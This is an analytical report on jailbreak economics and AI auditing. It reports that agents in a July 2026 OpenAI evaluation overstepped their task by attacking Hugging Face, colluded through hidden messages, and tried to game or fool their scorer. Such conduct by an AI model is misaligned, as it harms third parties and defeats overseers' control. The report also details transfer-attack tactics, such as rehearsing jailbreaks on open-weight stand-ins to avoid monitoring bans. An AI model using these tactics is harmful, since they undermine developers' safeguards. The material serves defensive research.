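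The bound gives no information about attacks outside the set. The rule assumes that attackers draw candidates from the same set as the testers and learn nothing from failures. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much, but the team notes that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, supports this. Fixed disguises for a request almost always failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

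GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far results can differ by method. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in mid-July, shortly after the institute had found them in round after round. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by then, and the institute's testers had inside information and could adapt. At an assumed $300 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, well below the $14,000 bound.

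FAR.AI acknowledges most of these limits and calls its leaderboard a floor rather than "a clean bill of health". The low prices are the more solid finding, because a successful search sets an upper limit on the effort needed. These prices could inform the discoverability rating on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The price of breaking one model also matters to other companies, because when several models can give the same help, an attacker needs to break only the cheapest one.

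### The chance of being noticed

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack that broke defences which had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. But the attack set off many flags while searching.

The flags add a risk to searching that the other figures leave out. FAR.AI's prices cover only the queries, and the institute's testers have the developers' agreement, so they need not fear losing their accounts. OpenAI says that accounts which trigger its monitors often enough may face closer review, tighter restrictions or a ban, so a developer may notice a real attacker's search and stop it.

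In the earlier example, one candidate in 500 works and each test costs $0.10. Suppose each test also has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account banned. On average, the attacker will lose five accounts before finding a jailbreak. If a new account costs $20, the expected cost rises from $50 to $150. If the developer checks identities well enough that a banned attacker can't return, the attacker has only a one in six chance of ever succeeding, however much money they have. Those odds improve if the attack needs fewer queries or triggers fewer flags, but not if computing gets cheaper.

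Detection can also help developers repair flaws, because a long search leaves a record of what the attacker tried. The developer may be able to fix the flaw before the attacker succeeds, but only if someone reviews the flags in time. Monitoring can also hinder defenders, because it can't always distinguish honest researchers from criminals. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag useful defensive work, and offers verified researchers separate access. Without such access, bans could deter volunteers who would have reported a jailbreak, much as the threat of a lawsuit deters people from reporting flaws in closed software.

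Ordinary software rarely offers this protection, because someone who has a copy of a program can search it for years on their own computer without its maker ever knowing. With a hosted AI model, every attempt passes through the developer's servers. Open-weight models are like ordinary software, so an attacker can search one without setting off any flags. If the jailbreaks found this way also worked on hosted models, they would undermine detection there too.

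## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

An attacker who wants to jailbreak a hosted model can first search for jailbreaks on an open-weight model, unobserved, and then send the hosted model only the ones that worked. A jailbreak transfers if it works on both models. If jailbreaks transfer often, hiding a model's weights and monitoring its users protect it much less than you would expect from the difficulty of searching it directly.

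In the earlier example, where one candidate in 500 worked and each test had a 1 in 100 chance of a permanent ban, the attacker had a one in six chance of succeeding before a ban. Suppose the attacker first looks for jailbreaks on a stand-in model, and a fifth of those that work there also work on the target. They need about five tests on the target instead of 500, and their chance of succeeding before a ban rises to about 95%. If only 2% work on the target, the chance is still about two in three. These figures assume that the jailbreaks succeed or fail independently, but ten variants of one trick may all fail together.

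In 2023, researchers used open-weight models to produce strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a harmful request, also jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude and other hosted models. That method now rarely transfers. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts the 2023 method produced on the open-weight Qwen3-8B worked 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts from the paper's own method worked 64% and 71% of the time.

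### What makes a good stand-in

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the two models, because some pairs share more weaknesses than others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful instructions and collected ten responses from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. An AI judge scored each response from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for full help with the harmful request. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score over the ten responses, and counted it as successful on a target model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

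Angell and his co-authors compared the models using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. For each prompt, the researchers found its neighbours in each model, meaning the 100 prompts with the closest representations. The similarity score for two models is the number of neighbour links that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one, so it is higher when more of the links are shared. Because the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

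The researchers then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

An attacker can also make a stand-in more similar to its target. Angell and colleagues trained open-weight models to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one case, this raised the similarity between a Qwen model and a Gemma model from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated. A monitor for harmful requests would not flag the 52,000 instructions, although a developer might notice the volume. The targets were all open-weight models without separate filters,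 so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work against a commercial service.

An attack's success on the stand-in model is a less certain guide to whether it will work on the target than the similarity between the two models. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a search for jailbreaks. One aimed for the highest success rate, while the other favoured inputs where a small change could flip the model between refusing and complying. The first version generally did better when the search and test used the same model. But when the researchers searched on Qwen2.5-14B and tested on other models, the second did better on every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the first. The first version may fit its jailbreaks too closely to the quirks of one model, but the researchers did not test this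 explanation.

Attacks also transfer better between related models. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then train it further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that jailbreaks found on a pretrained model transferred significantly better to fine-tuned versions of that model than jailbreaks from unrelated models did. If a company builds its product on a public model, attackers can therefore practise on that model even if the company keeps its own version secret. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) likewise found that stand-in models chosen for their links to the hosted targets, such as a shared developer, worked better than randomly paired ones.

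However, a model's family name is only a rough guide to its ancestry. The jailbreaks that Wu and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-14B worked 61% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B but only 42% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as on a Llama model of similar size.

### Models that differ only in their training run

Two commercial models usually differ in data, size and safety training at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes. They started from 25 data recipes, each a way of selecting and mixing training text. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion parameters whose pretraining differed only in the seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave each of the 75 models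 the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

The researchers collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then calculated the correlation between these rates across prompts for every pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rose and fell together perfectly.

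| What the two models share | Correlation | Success of one model's top tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | Share of one model's reliable prompts that are reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A prompt counts as "reliable" here if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. By all three measures, most of the loss comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The correlations came in the same order for all 25 recipes. The data had more influence on how often a model broke, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

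Repeating a run from its original seed did not exactly reproduce the model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with the same seed, data and code. The resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe. Small variations in how the chips do the arithmetic are enough to change the course of training. So an attacker who stole a developer's data, code and seed, but not the weights, could not recreate the exact model. Weights are a little like a cryptographic key, since knowing the design isn't enough to recover them. Unlike a wrong guess at a key, though, another run of the same recipe is still useful to an attacker because it produces a good stand-in for the original model.

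The prompts included 91 attack templates, reusable texts that an attacker wraps around a harmful request. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. This seems to conflict with the finding that the tenth of prompts most effective on one model worked about 93% as well on a model from a different run.

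The two results are consistent because a ranking can change when success rates barely do. Suppose three templates succeed 80%, 78% and 76% of the time on one model, and 73%, 76% and 71% on another. The best template has changed, but an attacker who uses the first model's best template on the second still succeeds 73% of the time. Larger leads are more stable. Another training run on the same data reversed the order of two templates about a quarter of the time when one led by 10 to 20 percentage points, and about 9% of the time when it led by more than 20. An attacker needs only a template that works, so the change in ranking matters little to them. It matters more to a developer who uses the ranking to decide which attacks to defend against first, because the next training run may produce a different order.

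The data also suggest that a jailbreak template's general strength carries over well between models, while its success with a particular request depends much more on the run. Some templates are strong on every model, and some requests are easy to get through. When the researchers removed both effects, the difference in correlation between pairs of models from the same run and pairs that shared only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

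The 93% is probably too high for real attacks. The AI judge missed many refusals, and a manual check lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both models in a pair, they look more alike than they are. Human labels for four of the models still confirmed that models from the same run agree more closely. All 150 models also had the same architecture, size and safety training, so even the pairs with different data were more alike than two companies' products.

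A model's pattern of refusals also identifies its pretraining run. The researchers could always pick out, from 75 candidates, the model that shared a given model's run, and they succeeded 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. An attacker could try the same method to learn which public model a secret product was built from, then search that model for jailbreaks. The researchers tested this only on models with the same safety training in a different order, so heavier fine-tuning might hide the match.

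### From open-weight models to hosted ones

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer for 13 attack methods in *SoK*, a survey from May. They produced jailbreaks on four models and tried them on three others. The jailbreaks from the strongest method worked 43% of the time on average, and those from the weakest 4%. All three targets were open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so these rates don't measure transfer to hosted models. When the researchers used the strongest method directly on hosted models, it succeeded 95% of the time on the old GPT-3.5, 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never on o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

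Jailbreaks also transfer better in one direction than the other. For three of the methods, they worked better on the targets than on the models that produced them, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the targets' weaker defences. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern among open-weight models. Of the jailbreaks from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, 70% worked on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but only 2% of those from Qwen3-8B worked on gpt-oss-120B. Size alone doesn't explain this, since jailbreaks from the same Qwen model worked 64% of the time on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) also reports that small models are effective stand-ins for larger ones in their own family. Attackers seem to do best with a stand-in whose safeguards are at least as hard to break as the target's, which would make well-defended open-weight models the most useful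 to them.

Three of these studies tried jailbreaks from an open-weight model on hosted ones:

| Stand-in | Hosted target | Share of attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o-mini | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
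| Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% |

The gpt-oss-120B rows come from *ContextualJailbreak*, which replayed 40 successful jailbreaks word for word. The rows count a replay as successful if the AI judge scored the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harm. If only the top score counts, the rate falls to 17.5% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. gpt-oss-120B was also the judge, and nobody checked its scores by hand. The paper attributes the lower rates on Claude to Anthropic's safety training, but filters on the hosted service could also contribute. None of the three studies separates the two effects.

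Even when most jailbreaks fail to transfer, an attacker may need only a few attempts. Seven of the 40 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tried them in random order would need about five attempts on average to get one through. One success is enough to show that the model can fail, but it isn't enough for someone who needs a specific answer, because the search had tailored each jailbreak to a particular harmful request.

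All of these targets are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI, using mostly public techniques, found no universal jailbreak for either model, so attacks may transfer to the best-defended hosted models much less often than the table suggests.

### Why text transfers and internal changes do not

Someone who has a model's weights can also attack it without changing the text, by altering its internal representation directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation generally don't. They prove this for a simple network whose output is

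f(x) = w · φ(x).

Here φ(x) is a list of H numbers that represents the input x, and w is a list of weights that turns φ(x) into an output. A second network stores the same information in rotated coordinates, with its weights rotated to match, so the two networks always give the same output. A change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

If an attacker adds the same list of numbers d to each network's representation, the first output changes by w · d and the second by w · (Qd), where Q is the rotation that relates the two sets of coordinates. If Q is random and d is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the effect on the second averages zero and is typically about 1/√H as large. For H = 4,096, that is less than 2% of the original effect, and half the time it pushes the output in the opposite direction. Similarly, two people whose maps of a city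 are printed at different angles can both follow "go to the station", but "move three squares to the right" would send them in different directions.

Real models don't behave identically, so text attacks transfer less than perfectly. But in experiments, attacks through a model's ordinary inputs still transferred better than attacks that bypassed them. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Altered images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, or slightly less often, while changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Sequences of numbers fed directly into a language model could jailbreak it, but had almost no effect on independently trained models.

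Attacks did transfer between 13 versions of a single Llama model saved before and during fine-tuning. These versions still used nearly the same coordinates. The average similarity of their representations was above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

A string that jailbreaks one model can also jailbreak another. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 nonsense strings on each of four models. The strings that transferred best pushed a model's representation strongly away from its refusal direction, which is the difference between its average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. The same string can do this in two models even if their refusal directions have no numbers in common, because each model converts the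 text into its own coordinates.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction found in a model from one pretraining run works on a model from another. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised the average share of plainly harmful requests it didn't refuse from 26% to 94%. Removing a direction taken from another run had almost no effect. But after the researchers rotated that direction to fit the target's coordinates, removing it had about 90% of the effect of removing the target's own. They needed both models' internal representations of the same text to work out the rotation, and an attacker can't get those from a model with hidden weights.

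Many models that accept images use an added component to convert them into internal numbers, so an altered image acts more like a change to those numbers than like text. Gupta and colleagues use this to explain why earlier researchers failed to transfer image jailbreaks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports little success. Images optimised on a 7-billion-parameter model raised the success rate on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images made on an open-weight model got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its method looks for images that should work on many models, not just the one used to make them, so attackers can overcome the obstacle for images with more search effort.

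### What hidden weights still protect

Hiding a model's weights stops an attacker from training away its refusals or changing its representations. It also withholds information that would help guide the search for jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues used the internal numbers of open-weight models to steer their search, then converted the results into text, which lowered the average success rate only from 37% to 30%. Without the weights, an attacker has to work from the model's answers or use a stand-in, and every jailbreak that fails to transfer means another test on a service that may be monitored. This protection ends if the weights leak. A model that could rehearse on a copy of itself also wouldn't need a stand-in.

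Hidden weights don't protect against text that someone has already found to work elsewhere. For an attacker who uses a stand-in, the expected cost is roughly

(cost of finding a jailbreak on the stand-in + cost of one test on the target) ÷ transfer rate.

If a jailbreak costs $50 to find on the stand-in model and $1 to test on the target, the expected cost of finding one that works on the target is $340 when 15% transfer and $25,500 when 0.2% do. A developer who assumes the attacker must search the target directly, at a cost of $14,000, would overestimate the attacker's cost in the first case but not in the second. The attacker's cost therefore depends on other companies' open-weight releases as well as the developer's own safeguards, and it can fall without any change to the hosted model.

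Separate filters help against transferred attacks because the attacker's stand-in model doesn't include them. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters for this reason, and because developers can update them without retraining the model. Transfer can also help defenders. A jailbreak aimed at a large model often works on a small one too, so *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether the small model can screen prompts for the large one. Honest researchers can search open-weight models for flaws without risking a ban, but if a jailbreak transfers, they have several developers to notify.

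Results from small models support some of these conclusions better than others. Separate runs had partly different weaknesses for 25 data recipes at 1 billion parameters, and for one recipe at 150 million and 300 million. The mathematical argument about internal changes doesn't depend on a model being small. But the 93% figure comes only from models with 1 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether it rises or falls with size. Angell and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both cite the hypothesis that models represent the world more similarly as they grow, which would make attacks transfer more easily. Differences between companies' safety training and filters could outweigh that. A direct test would need several full pretraining runs of a large model. Chang and colleagues note that a single run with 7 billion parameters took another team about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. At commercial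 sizes, probably only the developers could afford the test.

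## Models that search for their own weaknesses

A copy of a model is the closest stand-in for it. A developer can use a copy to test the model or its successor before release, and an outsider can use one to attack the original. A model can also examine its own situation without being asked, as many AI agents did during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. A developer can try to fix the flaws its own tests find, but if an agent finds a flaw in the course of its work, the developer may not hear of it until the agent has used it.

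### How an automated audit works

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool with which one model audits another. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation or behaviour to test.
2. An auditor model builds a scenario from it. The auditor writes the target model's starting instructions, plays the user and invents tools for the target.
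3. The target works through the scenario, and the auditor makes up the result each time the target uses a tool. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the audits need little human work, developers can run many of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios, or 320 per model. A model fails an audit if the judge gives it 7 or more out of 10, a score that means the model attempted or carried out a clear violation.

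The Beam team drops any audit in which the target seems to have noticed the test, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. But this only removes the cases the judge detects. Another approach is to make audits more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the target cheated did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audits had not hidden much cheating.

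### How many planted failures auditors find

As with software, nobody has a full list of a real model's failures, so auditors can't tell what share they missed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the failures themselves. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests, and then trained the models not to disclose them.

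In each run, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best additional tool, which had another model write many passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but Petri's standard scenarios were not designed to bring out these behaviours. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

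Some of the misses happened after the auditor had seen the evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery. Auditors that read the summaries also questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them.

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model, compared with 15 of 16 with the best tool.

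These rates probably understate what current auditors can do, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But the test was easy in other respects. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge on their own. A developer auditing a new model also has no answer key showing which of ten guesses is right.

### Whether models know their own failures

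It might seem that a model should be the best auditor of itself, since it has access to its own workings. An argument in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points the other way. A second reviewer adds something only by catching faults that the first one missed, and the chance of that is

1 − (probability that both miss a fault ÷ probability that the first misses it).

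Suppose a model misses 20% of faults. A second reviewer that also misses 20%, independently, will catch 80% of the faults the first missed. If the two are so alike that both miss the same 15% of all faults, the second will catch only 25% of them. Copies from one pretraining run are vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, so a copy may be a poor second reviewer.

Privileged knowledge could make up for this. Researchers test for it by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, models learned to answer questions about their own responses to prompts, such as what the second character would be. They did better than other models trained on the same facts. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that other differences between the two models can cause such a gap.

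Later results conflict on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the experiments it examined, a simple statistical model given only the input matched the language model's own performance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that models do predict themselves better, because they share their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require them to observe their own processing.

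The important question for safety is whether a model can predict its own bad behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on 12 models (counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately), using nine evaluations of behaviours including lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who is wrong. They asked each model how often it would do such things in different situations, then compared its answers with what it did.

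| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

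Asking a model about itself was thus no better than asking it about AI in general, and it also introduced a bias. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. Some of the correlations may be low because the task was difficult, as the model saw only the opening situation in the longer evaluations.

Models predict their own refusals much more accurately. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in a new session. The predictions were right 80% to 96% of the time, but only 56% to 79% of the time for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These requests matter most because the safeguard is least reliable for them. Gondil didn't check how well another model could have predicted the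 refusals, many of which would have been obvious to anyone.

Models also misjudge their abilities. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it could complete, though most predicted success better than chance. On present evidence, a developer will learn more about a model's flaws by testing it on tasks than by asking it to describe them.

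### An outsider with a copy

An outsider also has to choose between asking a model about its weaknesses and running it to find them. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents working in simulated business software. The same model did every job, including diagnosing each failed attack and writing the next one. The researchers varied only which session diagnosed the failure and which wrote the new attack.

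When a separate session made the diagnosis and wrote the next attack, 57.3% of attacks eventually succeeded. The rate rose to 63.2% when the session that had just resisted the attack made the diagnosis, but fell to 46.2% when that session also had to write the next attack. One reason for the fall was that refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%. In one setup where the model seldom refused, the success rate still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%, apparently because the model wrote weaker attacks.

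A model's reluctance to attack itself offers little protection, since an outsider can hand the diagnosis to another session. The better diagnosis also doesn't require deep self-knowledge. The session still had a record of its reasoning during the attack, and the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points when Kang and colleagues removed it.

OpenAI ran a large automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and also trained an attacking model by having it compete against defending models. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), this model's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. If outsiders build similar attackers, they will more easily find flaws in models that developers stopped testing long ago.

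### The July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software vulnerabilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff of that AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but very few refrained. Around 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal research prototype, not intended for release.

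ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can exploit 30% to 40% of its targets in the intended way, and agents with such targets began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generates its correct answers. But they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they got the answer. Although OpenAI ran no such check, the agents spent days trying to learn about it or fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

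The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, which seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts.

These figures are tentative. AI agents classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check their work closely. The model METR used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. But the messages fit the same explanation, since METR believes most of the activity in the day or more before the attack went into plans to trick the scorer.

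Tests often rely on obscurity, because the system being tested doesn't know how it will be scored. In this case, the agents did not know that OpenAI had left out the transcript check. This may have stopped some of them from submitting an answer that would have passed, but it also gave them a reason to search, and they searched far outside the test. A secret like this has to be kept from every agent, since one that discovers it can tell the rest. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

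In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a simpler version of the events to see whether testing could have predicted them. Working only from general descriptions, automated auditors brought out all four of the behaviours that led to the attack. The rarest, asking other agents for help, took by far the most computing. When a model reviewed each batch of audits and suggested new ideas, the computing needed for an 80% chance of seeing this behaviour fell by a factor of 2.2.

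However, Slocum and colleagues wrote those descriptions after the incident. Standard tests did not cover most of the behaviours, because nobody had expected them to matter. In the reconstruction, some agents also read the code that scored them and changed their behaviour to suit it. They decided that asking other agents for help, the misbehaviour the researchers were measuring, would raise their score. The team had to exclude those runs.

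### When a test should stay secret

Secret test questions are still useful for measurement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of all scenarios and fails 10 of the 100 in a public test. The developer trains it until it passes all 100. If the model learned only how to handle those ten, it will still misbehave in almost 10% of new scenarios, and it would fail about ten of a second set of 100 that the developer had held back. Keeping the second set secret lets the developer measure the failure rate accurately, but it doesn't make the model safer. Blandfort and Pawar took this precaution in their study, choosing their methods on one part of the data and scoring them once on another.

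A developer can replace held-back scenarios if they leak, just as they could replace a cryptographic key. The scoring method and the barriers around a test are more like the design of a cipher, and Kerckhoffs's principle suggests building them as though the model already knows them. ExploitGym's correct answers came from a formula with an adjustable starting value, and one agent confirmed that the default value gives the answer to its task. If OpenAI had used a new random value for each run and kept it out of the agents' reach, the agents could not have calculated the answers even if they knew the formula.

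Realism can serve a similar purpose in tests of behaviour. If a test looks just like ordinary work, information about how audits work is of little use to a model, because it can't tell when it is being audited. The third version of Petri has an add-on that runs audits with a model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in use. Results from Kissane and colleagues suggest that audits are still some way from passing for real use, so models may recognise many of them for now.

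Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether a test is any good. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. An organization like this could publish how it tests and scores models while keeping the scenarios secret, even from the companies whose models it tests.

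## Whether repair keeps pace with discovery

Finding a flaw protects people only if someone then repairs it. Automated search speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it can still shift the balance toward attackers, because repair involves slow human work and attackers can find the same flaw while that work goes on.

### A race for one flaw

Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of a per year, so that they would need 1/a years on average, and defenders find it at a rate of d. Once the defenders have found it, the repair takes T years. Attackers may find the flaw before the defenders do, which has probability a/(a + d). Otherwise the defenders find it first, but the attackers may still find it during the repair. The chance of finding it within a time T is 1 − e^(−aT), so the total probability that attackers have the flaw before the repair is

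a/(a + d) + d/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−aT)).

For example, if a = 0.1, d = 0.3 and T = 43 days, attackers need ten years on average to find the flaw, and defenders need a little over three. Attackers have about a 26% chance of finding it in time over the flaw's whole life, but only about 8.5% within the first year, because there is a two in three chance that neither side has found it by then.

If both sides search a hundred times faster, defenders still find the flaw first three times out of four. But attackers now need only 36.5 days on average to find it, less than the 43 days the repair takes. Their chance of finding it before defenders repair it therefore rises to about 77%, nearly all of it within the first year. If the repair took 2 days, their chance would be about 29%.

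| Speed of search | Repair takes 43 days | Repair takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides slow (a = 0.1, d = 0.3) | 26% | 25% |
| Both sides 100 times faster | 77% | 29% |
| Only defenders 100 times faster | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Only attackers 100 times faster | 99% | 97% |

When both sides are slow, a quicker repair barely helps, because obscurity made attackers unlikely to find the flaw during those six weeks anyway. When both sides are fast, obscurity no longer gives defenders that time, and the result depends largely on how long the repair takes.

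Real flaws differ in their rates. An obvious flaw may already belong in the second row of the table while a subtle one is still in the first, and each improvement in search tools moves more flaws from the first row to the second. The formula also assumes, not quite correctly, that defenders repair every flaw they find and that their work gives attackers no clues.

### How long repair takes

To repair a flaw, the software's maintainers have to write and release a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

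The 43 days in the example come from the second stage. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, covers vulnerabilities that CISA lists because attackers are known to have used them. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations.

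The organisations had more to fix, but they were not working more slowly. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. When teams closed one of these vulnerabilities on a system, they took a median of nine days, the same as before. But the number of instances to close rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. After four weeks, 35% were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier. As Sistany points out, the median counts only the instances that teams closed, so it doesn't reflect the fall in the share they closed.

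In 2025, organisations closed 30% more vulnerability instances before CISA listed the vulnerability, but the share of all instances closed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need to automate it. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the growth in the workload is hard to dispute. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Mythos Preview, so the newest search tools did not cause this growth but may add to it.

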